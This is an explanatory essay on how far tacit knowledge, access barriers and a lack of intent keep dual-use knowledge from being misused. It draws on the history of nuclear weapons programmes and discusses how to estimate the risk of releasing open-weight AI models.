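# How well society can estimate its safety from dual-use knowledge: nuclear proliferation and the open release of AI

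## What stops people from using dangerous knowledge that is already public?

Dual-use knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Nuclear physics is the standard example, since power stations and bombs both rely on an understanding of fission, but much of modern biology and chemistry is dual-use too. Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies security policy, describes AI tools that speed up drug discovery and the design of personalised therapies, and warns that the same tools can reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make a biological weapon.

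Much dual-use knowledge is public, in textbooks, journals and declassified archives, yet people very rarely use it to kill on a large scale. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to the Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history.

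Since the knowledge is already public, some of the protection must come from skills that are hard to write down, some from materials, equipment and organisations that are hard to get, and some from the fact that few people want to commit mass murder. How much each contributes matters for policy. A government that tightens export controls on nuclear equipment is assuming that equipment is a large part of the obstacle. A company that publishes an open-weight model, meaning an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is assuming that a lack of what the model can teach was not what held dangerous people back. If that assumption is wrong, the company cannot recall the model.

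### What documents leave out

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and pass on without personal contact, such as a formula, a blueprint or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice or from one another, and that documents do not fully convey. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Their full definition, which Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Tacit knowledge is a much stronger barrier to misuse if it cannot be written down than if nobody has written it down yet, because in the second case someone could soon do so.

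The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. British police of the time kept 550 slides of facial features, such as eyes and lips, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Similarly, medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to diagnose by seeing patients.

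Polanyi's explanation for this was that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up. Attending to the particulars instead spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Polanyi argued that teaching a skill always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes through intelligent effort by discovering something the teacher could not say. He later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

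Polanyi did not think the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge was fixed. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which may help in training, though the learner must still discover how to combine them. Some later writers on management went further and claimed that firms can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, a reading that *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* calls an "egregious misrepresentation" of Polanyi's model. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that Polanyi also had a political motive, since he feared state planning of science and wanted to show that the state could never possess what working scientists know. That does not discredit his example of the cyclist, but it is a reason to look for evidence from laboratories too.

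The early cyclotrons suggest that published papers are not always enough to reproduce a technology. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles between the poles of a large magnet. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley built the first ones in the early 1930s and published many papers about them, but Dennis writes that only people who had already built a cyclotron managed to build another elsewhere. When Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the decade, wanted a cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

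Berkeley Lab's own history, *The Headmaster and His School*, gives an idea of what the papers left out. Until 1936 the staff improvised, adjusting the magnet with bits of metal and sealing the vacuum tank with wax that cracked under stress. They could spend days looking for a new leak. Prospective builders came to Berkeley from around the world, then went home to build their own cyclotrons. Japanese visitors reproduced every detail they had seen, including the stopgaps. This made sense if they could not tell which details mattered. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering artificial radioactivity, tried to build a cyclotron on his own, got the magnet design wrong and needed help from Berkeley.

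This evidence has limits. Berkeley Lab makes a softer claim than Dennis does, saying that "almost all" the cyclotron laboratories of 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley. Those ties also don't prove that the laboratories needed Berkeley's help. Berkeley welcomed visitors, so most builders had no reason to find out whether they could have managed from the papers alone. Joliot's attempt comes closest to a test, but it is a single case, and he was exceptionally able. It fits the view that missing tacit knowledge causes delays and mistakes, but it doesn't show whether he would have succeeded unaided in another year or two.

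### When a machine takes over the skill

This kind of barrier can also shrink. The usual example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory technique that copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. Dennis writes that in PCR's early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work.

*The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) describes how the inventor also had trouble making the method work. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, had the idea in April 1983. His first two experiments failed that autumn, and he saw faint signs of success in December, but his colleagues did not get reliable results until November 1984. The procedure was still slow and laborious because the heating in each round ruined the enzyme that did the copying,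 and someone had to add more. The team then switched to a heat-resistant enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs, which made automation possible. Machines that ran the heating and cooling automatically went on sale in November 1987, together with kits of ready-made ingredients. By 1989 the joint venture that sold them had net sales of more than $26 million a year.

Tucker's *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011) counted PCR among the techniques that were by then within reach of undergraduates. Such a change is usually called de-skilling, which means that a technology comes to require less tacit knowledge from its users. Nobody had to put the manual skill that PCR once required into words, because engineers built equipment that made it unnecessary. The philosophical dispute over whether tacit knowledge can ever become explicit therefore matters less for security than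 it first seems to, since a task may stop requiring a skill even if nobody can describe it.

The history of PCR does not generalise to every technique. Jordan and Lynch (1998), in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, interviewed scientists, technicians and forensic workers who used PCR. They found that, a decade after its invention, it was standardised in many settings but still an "often problematic" procedure in others. Tucker also describes plant-breeding research between 1925 and 1955, when agricultural interests promised that X-rays, radium and chemicals would soon let amateur gardeners create their own varieties. New roses and orchids appeared, but the promised revolution in amateur breeding did not happen.

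In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, argues that analysts since the 1980s have said that each new technology reduces the skill needed to make biological weapons. The real obstacles, she argues, were building up tacit knowledge and combining many stages of work into one functioning programme. Her point is compatible with the PCR story, because one step of a long task can become trivial while the whole task stays hard, until the remaining hard steps become trivial too.

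Barriers can also return, because skills decay without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented". Any measurement of how much tacit knowledge protects society should therefore say when it was made. For example, an estimate of the skill PCR required in 1985 was a poor guide by 1988.

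### Access barriers, and the people who never try

An access barrier is any obstacle other than a lack of knowledge. Some materials and equipment are scarce, some are expensive, and governments license the sale of others. A project also needs money, time and enough organisation to recruit specialists, keep them working together and combine their results into one product. The risk of being caught is also a barrier.

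These barriers reinforce one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that export controls push a covert programme to buy from scattered suppliers whose goods may not fit together, which creates new technical problems and exposes gaps in skill. Secrecy also hinders a programme, because the management methods that hide it stop its members from learning from each other. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of an inspection or a police visit alone could make a weapons programme halt work and move its equipment.

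Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that produces the explosion), a working design, the means to make the parts, and an organisation that can sustain the effort for years. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge makes such a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but does not stop a state that has the resources and the time.

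Lack of intent is separate from all of these barriers. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Transformer, thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people do not want to commit it: "They're busy." A doctorate in microbiology removes most of the knowledge barrier but does not change whether its holder wants to cause harm. Thousands of biologists harm no one, but this is weak evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, because most biologists probably do not want to make them.

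Barriers matter only for the few people who would otherwise use dangerous knowledge to do harm. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had the will and the means to make the nerve agent sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. The attack could have killed hundreds or more, but the cult never worked out how to release the sarin effectively.

In practice, intent and difficulty are hard to separate. The risk of arrest can stop a project that is under way, and it can also deter someone from starting one. Difficulty in general both causes attempts to fail and discourages people from trying, since a person who thinks a plan is hopeless will usually drop it. If the difficulty is removed, more of those who try will succeed, and more people may try.

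### Three quantities

The protective effect of a barrier can now have a definition. Let *p* be the chance that a certain harm occurs in a given year with the barrier in place, and let *q* be the chance in a world that is the same except that the barrier is gone. Then

protective effect = *q* / *p*.

A value of 1 means the barrier does nothing, and a value of 100 means the harm would be 100 times as likely without it.

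We can estimate only *p* from history, because *q* applies to a world in which nobody has lived. Even *p* is hard to estimate when the harm is rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to tell whether knowledge or something else is the barrier that matters.

More years of data would not solve the problem, as a made-up example shows. Two worlds each average one attack per century, so *p* is 1 percent a year in both. In the busy world, somebody tries every year and has a 1 percent chance of success. In the quiet world, there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody tries, and an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. Now suppose the barrier is removed, so that anyone who tries succeeds half the time, but the number of attempts stays the same.

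| | Busy world | Quiet world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 100% | 5% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, with the barrier | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of an attack in a year, with the barrier (*p*) | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of an attack in a year, without it (*q*) | 50% | 2.5% |
| Protective effect (*q* / *p*) | 50 | 2.5 |

The two worlds have the same history of attacks, but the barrier provides twenty times as much protection in one as in the other. A full count of failed attempts would distinguish them, but people who fail at a secret project tend to keep it secret, and those who gave up before starting leave nothing to count. If easier success also led more people to try, the barrier would provide even more protection, by an amount that is just as hard to observe.

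Uplift is narrower and easier to measure. It is the gain in a person's chance of completing a task when AI is added to the tools already available. In the example, uplift raises the chance that an attempt succeeds but does not change the chance that anyone makes one. Researchers can measure it by giving the AI to one group of volunteers and withholding it from another. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing performance with and without AI to quantify risk. However, volunteers do a harmless stand-in task under supervision, so a trial measures the change in skill but not how that change affects *p*.

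Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what existing tools already make possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines it as a difference from a chosen baseline, whereas the protective effect is a ratio. A release that completely removed a barrier would add *q* − *p*, which is 49 percentage points a year in the busy world and 1.5 in the quiet one. Anyone who states the marginal risk of such a release is therefore also assuming something about the barrier's protective effect, even if they don't mention it.

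Developers also differ in the baseline they choose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without large language models, which it estimates from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. Others compare a new model with the models already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* considers that comparison unsafe on its own for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by a fifth, no single increase would look alarming, but the final risk would be about six times the original.

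## Why is a nuclear weapon hard to build when the physics is known?

Nuclear weapons are a good case for studying tacit knowledge, because several governments have built them with different amounts of help and historians have reconstructed much of what happened. Most of the physics has been public throughout. In 1945 the United States government published the Smyth Report, a reasonably detailed history of its wartime bomb project, which alarmed the more cautious British. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* mentions reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT had drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. By the late 1980s there was even an illustrated coffee-table book on the subject. If builders needed only documents, any state could have a bomb soon after acquiring enough fissile material.

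MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, know-how that documents do not convey. They drew on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, records of later programmes, and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. They reasoned that if tacit knowledge matters, a group that has had no contact with earlier builders should find the work about as hard as the first builders did, and a group that tries to copy an existing weapon should end up with something different.

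Their claim that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" follows from the same reasoning. After a break of perhaps two generations in weapons design, engineers would still have the diagrams but would have to work out again how to use them. The claim needs qualifying, though, because the new builders, unlike the first, would know that the task is possible, and some of the skills would survive in the nuclear power industry and in conventional arms work. Nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon, either. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as part of a larger "unmaking", in which a state also dissolves the institutions and supply of materials behind its weapons.

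### Los Alamos

The physicists who planned the American bomb expected fissile material to be hard to produce but easy to turn into a weapon. Edward Teller recalled that his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory, wrote that the theoretical problems probably needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". The first plan for the laboratory, made that autumn, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

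In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits at Los Alamos five lectures that explained the basic idea of the bomb and summarized the relevant physics quantitatively. Much of the remaining work was engineering. The physicists had assumed that they could buy some of the main components from the armed forces, but they ended up developing them at the laboratory. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were used to handling tiny samples. On one problem outside nuclear physics, the physicists' work was too mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, arrived and supplied the missing intuition.

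Dennis adds that the Americans already had useful skills from a hobby. Almost every technically inclined young man of the period built and repaired amateur radios, so the laboratory's recruits could already solder and read circuit diagrams. A country whose physicists had no such hobby would have had more to learn, though no list of requirements for a bomb would have included these skills.

Los Alamos is good evidence that brilliant physicists can underestimate engineering by a factor of dozens, but it is weaker evidence that the engineering knowledge was tacit, meaning that nobody could have written it down. Part of the growth in staff came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. The worst crisis came in 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from reactors differed from the small samples that physicists had studied before. The laboratory abandoned one of its designs that July,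 and colleagues had to persuade Oppenheimer not to resign. The missing knowledge in that case was a fact that could be stated in a sentence. MacKenzie concedes that some of the other missing knowledge may also have been explicit, but familiar to metallurgists and engineers rather than to physicists. He thinks the record suggests otherwise, but historians had not studied it with this question in mind.

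### Copying from documents and from memory

The Soviet and British programmes come closer to a test, because both began by trying to copy the bomb the Americans had already exploded.

The Soviet team had documents from the American project but no one who had worked on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had already begun his own design but judged it safer to copy the American one. When he asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists were inexperienced in mass production, so in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, sooner than Western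 experts had expected. It came four years after the documents arrived, which was slightly longer than the original project had taken.

Khariton later said that the material from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". He had a reason to play it down, because he would otherwise have had to share the credit with a spy. The documents did save some effort, because the team knew which approaches had worked and did not have to pursue as many at once. But much of the four years went into building an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and a description of a bomb could not have made that faster.

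More than twenty British scientists had worked across the divisions of Los Alamos before an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. They had to leave the written records behind, so they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs, whose spying had sharpened his recall, was the most useful contributor. The manual was meant to spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work".

Experience at Los Alamos saved the British team little work. The former Los Alamos staff could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them had been involved in every part of the work, and knowing what a part should be like did not tell them how to make it. They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results had stayed in America. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952, the programme employed more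 than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. The team wanted the safety of a proven design, but it changed that design in 1950 because of worries about accidents, and again in 1951. The test succeeded in October 1952, five years after work began.

MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the first five programmes:

| Programme | Work began | First test | Help from earlier weapons programmes |
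|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed documents, no people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known help with design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training in nuclear engineering, little help with design |

Both of MacKenzie and Spinardi's predictions hold up reasonably well here. No later programme was faster than the first, and the British copy differed from the original. The Soviet copy was very close, with small differences. But if personal contact were decisive, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union, and it took a year longer. Stalin gave the Soviet project absolute priority, while British organisations with other priorities obstructed the release of skilled staff to the British one. France, with no known help on design, took as long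 as Britain. Resources and political urgency affected how long these programmes took at least as much as know-how did, and five cases are too few to separate their effects.

Pakistan's later case is a cleaner test of whether having a design is enough, but the evidence is less certain. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested. Pakistan still needed several years to master an important part of the design, and one official quoted by MacKenzie compared it to a recipe, which does not guarantee success at the first attempt. Dennis, relying on press accounts, writes that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and that this seems to have made little difference to Pakistan's speed. If these accounts are right, Pakistan's main obstacle was not a lack of documents or of an initial supply of material.

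All these programmes had to produce their own fissile material while they worked on the weapon, except perhaps Pakistan's, which reportedly received some as a gift from China. The dates therefore don't show how long the design work alone would have taken, and MacKenzie explicitly rejects any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon".

### Livermore's failed tests

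The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. In this well-documented case, the designers did not have to wait for fissile material because they could draw on the national stock. Staff with the right clearance could also read what Los Alamos had written, but few of the staff had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The core of the group was about forty people from Berkeley, half of them recent physics PhDs.

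Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first left more than half of its 300-foot steel tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, also fell far short of the expected yield. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, blamed inexperience. Tom Ramos, who wrote a book about Livermore's history, says in Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020) that Bradbury saw the failures as proof of his earlier warning that the new laboratory would lack expertise, and urged the government to confine it to supporting Los Alamos's tests. Bradbury had opposed the laboratory from the beginning, so he was not a neutral judge. Ramos, who had read some three dozen documents from the time, emphasizes that there was too little physical data about the unusual material Livermore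 had chosen. If Ramos is right, the missing knowledge was again explicit, and Los Alamos did not have it either.

Both Livermore tests also explored a new kind of design rather than repeating what Los Alamos knew how to do. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history describes a deliberate commitment to be a "new ideas" laboratory. Every foreign programme that MacKenzie examined seems to have succeeded with its first test, and he admits that this counts against a strong version of his thesis. The results probably differed because Livermore, as the second laboratory in a country that already had a working arsenal, could risk failure on a new design. A government with one bomb's worth of plutonium and its prestige at stake will choose the design it trusts most.

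Livermore's experience therefore shows that able newcomers could not predict from documents how a new design would behave, but not that they would have failed with an old one. The two and a half years between the laboratory's opening and its first success are the closest this record comes to a measure of how long weapon design takes without the delay of making material. But the laboratory was rich, grew from 75 people to about 1,000 in its first year, and was attempting a harder task than building a first bomb.

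### Ten years to train a designer

By the 1980s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still depended on judgement. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook but gave up, saying it was "too dynamic."

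A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and learned mostly by working beside older colleagues. Dennis also gives roughly ten years, and says that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only 50 people at that level. MacKenzie's interviewees said the number peaked at 80 around 1976 and was about 50 in the late 1980s.

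Many of these people had a reason to stress tacit knowledge, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that skills nobody can write down must be kept up through practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi checked for this bias and found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have liked to claim that their programs were sufficient.

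The ten years are still a poor guide to how long a new nuclear state would need. Designers needed that long to master compact, efficient weapons that worked close to the point of failure, where small errors matter. For larger and simpler weapons, one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi, much of the physics is "quite forgiving". The United States exploded a bomb after three years and the Soviet Union after four, though neither had any trained designers when it started.

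The interviews also suggest that experts' confidence can rise as their skill decays, which would make asking them a bad way to find out how much skill is left. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. People who were there recalled that trust in the computer programs grew during the pause as senior staff left, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, one experiment showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many existing weapons. At a 1993 meeting of 22 leading current and retired Los Alamos staff, one participant said the scary part of a permanent test ban was that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons.

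### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore tried to find out how far public documents would take a newcomer. In the early 1960s, analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the possibility that an unknown number of further states might acquire nuclear weapons. In spring 1964, the laboratory asked two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" for such a country. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

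The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, has collected what the government has released. The physicists could use only open literature, together with unclassified computing and technical support from the laboratory. They communicated in writing with their oversight committee, whose members feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away. The isolation was not perfect, since the final report has a section on possible security leaks, which censors have blacked out. The work was supposed to last one year but took nearly three, and required about three person-years of labour.

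The result was a design on paper, which underwent what the participants called a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and the weapons laboratories in the style of a television news programme. They considered their design credible without a real explosion. According to Dobson, a senior designer named James Frank told them after their last presentation at Livermore that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

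The experiment assumed that the imaginary country had factories, laboratories and plutonium. Nobody produced fissile material, made any parts or exploded anything. An appendix identified plutonium as the weapon's major expense, estimating that the facilities to produce it would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus roughly $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred.

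People who think nuclear weapons are easy to design cite the experiment's result. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) concludes that three recent PhDs "with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". Popular versions go further. The subheading of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the physicists as "building The Bomb".

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks it is misleading to cite the design as a success, though he doesn't claim that it was a failure. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) points out that two Livermore reviewers ran their own calculations, using computer programs the young physicists didn't have, and got different numbers. The reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The censored report contains no sign that anyone except the designers expected the weapon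 to work as planned, and Frank's remark became public decades later, as a recollection.

Records collected since then weaken part of his case. A 1967 State Department notice describes the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design", and Frank called the experiment a success in a briefing. Officials at the time evidently believed it had worked, but the calculations that would settle whether they were right remain secret.

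Some of Frank's remarks also supported the sceptics. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also told his audiences that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints. The participants noted that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to read.

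Finding physicists in the top quarter is not hard for a state, though, because even a country with only forty physicists would have ten of them. If the design was sound, the experiment suggests that Oppenheimer's guess of 1942 was not absurd for the theoretical work, and that the thousands of staff at Los Alamos were mostly doing other work. If so, the two camps are citing the same result about different tasks. A few good physicists may be able to produce a plausible design from a library, but every known programme needed years and a large organisation to make the material and the parts and to find out whether the weapon worked.

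### What a delay is worth

Dennis thinks that missing tacit knowledge delays a determined state but does not stop it, and calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese histories fit this description. But all four programmes succeeded, so they cannot show whether a lack of tacit knowledge has stopped others.

Iraq began its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a good deal of foreign equipment, yet it had no weapon by the Gulf War of 1991. Observers identified a lack of skilled personnel as the programme's main weakness. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also wrecked Iraq's reactor. The lack of skill helped to delay the programme, but inspectors ended it by dismantling it after Iraq lost the war.

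A delay is therefore worth as much as the chance that something stops the programme in the meantime. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *h* that exposure, a diplomatic bargain, a war or a change of government ends it. If missing know-how adds *d* years to the work, the chance that the programme survives the extra time is (1 − *h*)^*d*, and so, for a programme already under way,

protective effect = 1 / (1 − *h*)^*d*.

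For a delay of five years, the protective effect is about 1.1 if *h* is 2 percent, which is almost no protection, 1.7 if it is 10 percent, and 4.2 if it is 25 percent. The same gap in skill can therefore give little protection or a lot, depending on what inspectors, spies and diplomats do. In South Africa, the delay gave little protection. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, note that American intelligence could follow the South African programme in reasonable detail. South Africa still built its bombs, and dismantled them in the early 1990s by its own decision.

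States can also shorten the delay in ways that look innocent. Carrigan found that successful programmes sent their own people abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear research, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Successful programmes almost never hired foreign weapons scientists. Individual gaps in know-how may also close quickly. Iranian engineers probably lost only weeks tracing one mysterious fault in their centrifuges.

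This excludes governments that never tried because they thought they could not succeed. In the early postwar years, many people in France believed that only a superpower could build a bomb. Britain's test in October 1952 undermined that belief, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to building one. The British test gave France no known design secrets, but it showed that a country of France's size could build a bomb.

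## How much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons is due to difficulty?

Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and nine still have them. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013) reports a common view that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they wished, although Hymans himself disputes it. The gap between ten and forty might exist because building a bomb is so hard that most attempts fail, or because few governments want one.

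The number of nuclear states cannot show how much of the slow spread is due to difficulty, because a low number can result from either few attempts or a low rate of success. This is the attribution problem. Suppose that forty states are able to try to build the bomb. If all forty try and each has a 25 percent chance of success, about ten will get it. If only ten try and all of them succeed, there will also be ten nuclear states.

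If a smuggling network or a new technology doubles every state's chance of success, the first world gains ten more nuclear states, but the second gains none because everyone who tries there already succeeds. If a crisis doubles the number of governments that want a bomb, the second world gains ten more and the first gains none because every government there is already trying. New obstacles have the same effect in both worlds. Halving the chance of success leaves about five nuclear states in each, so a government could see that its export controls were working and still not know which world it was in.

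### Seventeen attempts

Nuclear weapons projects leave a better record than terrorist plots because they take years and employ hundreds or thousands of people. Hymans counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, in which the top leadership had clearly committed to producing a bomb, and leaves out tentative research and diplomatic bluffs. Ten of the seventeen succeeded.

These figures place the real world between the two invented ones. If forty states were capable, including all seventeen that launched projects, then 23 never tried and seven tried without getting a bomb. There would have been seventeen nuclear states if every project had succeeded, and about 24 if all forty states had tried and succeeded at the observed rate. By this rough count, the lack of attempts explains more of the gap between capable and nuclear states than the failures do.

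But the count can understate or overstate the role of difficulty. It leaves out governments that didn't try because of the difficulty, as France didn't until Britain's test. It also includes every abandoned project as a failure, although governments sometimes abandon projects for political reasons. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

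Surprisingly, later nuclear weapons projects did worse than earlier ones. Hymans (2012) pointed out in *Foreign Affairs* that all seven projects launched before 1970 had produced a bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, only three had succeeded (Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's), and they had taken about seventeen years. Six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

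Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the seventeen projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about once in 160 times. Hymans knew the outcomes when he chose his dividing line, which makes the pattern somewhat less impressive, but the difference between the early and later projects is still large.

Later projects could draw on more published science, more trained physicists and a black market in equipment. If technical difficulty had been the main limit, Hymans argues, projects should have become faster and more successful over time. Instead they became slower and less successful, so either some other obstacle had grown or the states that tried after 1970 were less able to succeed.

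### Centrifuges within reach

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, has made the best-known case that technology no longer holds back the spread of nuclear weapons. His argument concerns the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium by separating its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts that the wartime Manhattan Project considered centrifuges but gave them up because they kept breaking down, and chose a more expensive method that was more certain to work. Around 1960, when better centrifuges were in development, a US government report held by the Wilson Center warned that they could let as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries produce uranium for weapons.

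Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this technical change has already happened. Nearly all states, he writes, can make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he said he had examined 21 programmes and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as once state-of-the-art manufacturing tools became ordinary.

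Summaries of the paper give two different figures. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges using, in Kemp's words, "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins's figure doesn't show how many states managed this easily, because a rich country can do without help and still spend heavily. Some programmes were small, though. Australia's began in the 1960s with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. A Brazilian programme started with perhaps ten to twenty people and later employed more than 100.

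Most states that developed centrifuges, including Australia, Brazil, Italy and Sweden, did not build a weapon. Kemp suggests that such governments faced no grave threat and valued their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than a bomb.

Kemp's best evidence on how much difficulty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is that Italy and Sweden learned to enrich uranium but did not build weapons. The difficulty of enrichment therefore cannot have been what held them back. Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to the threats and desire for status that make states want nuclear weapons. He would keep export controls, which still hinder the spread of advanced centrifuges and other ways to make fissile material.

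An enrichment plant is not yet a weapon. A more serious problem for Kemp's argument is that many of the countries that found centrifuges easy to make did not want weapons. Sweden, for example, had strong industry, could buy parts openly and had no reason to hide its work. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on how the technology spread, takes the opposite view from Kemp on the states that caused the most concern. It holds that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and therefore turned to illicit foreign suppliers.

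A state that bought the machines abroad may have been able to build them but been in a hurry. But Italy's experience is a poor guide to what Libya could do. Kemp may be right that difficulty no longer restrains most states, even if it still restrains some of the few determined to have a bomb.

### How well-funded projects failed

Kemp says running a research and development programme is the one part that remains hard, and he thinks this difficulty limited Libya and possibly Iraq. Hymans thinks it is the main reason projects slowed down almost everywhere. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he criticises "proliferation determinism", the idea that the bomb is now fairly easy to build, so its spread is inevitable.

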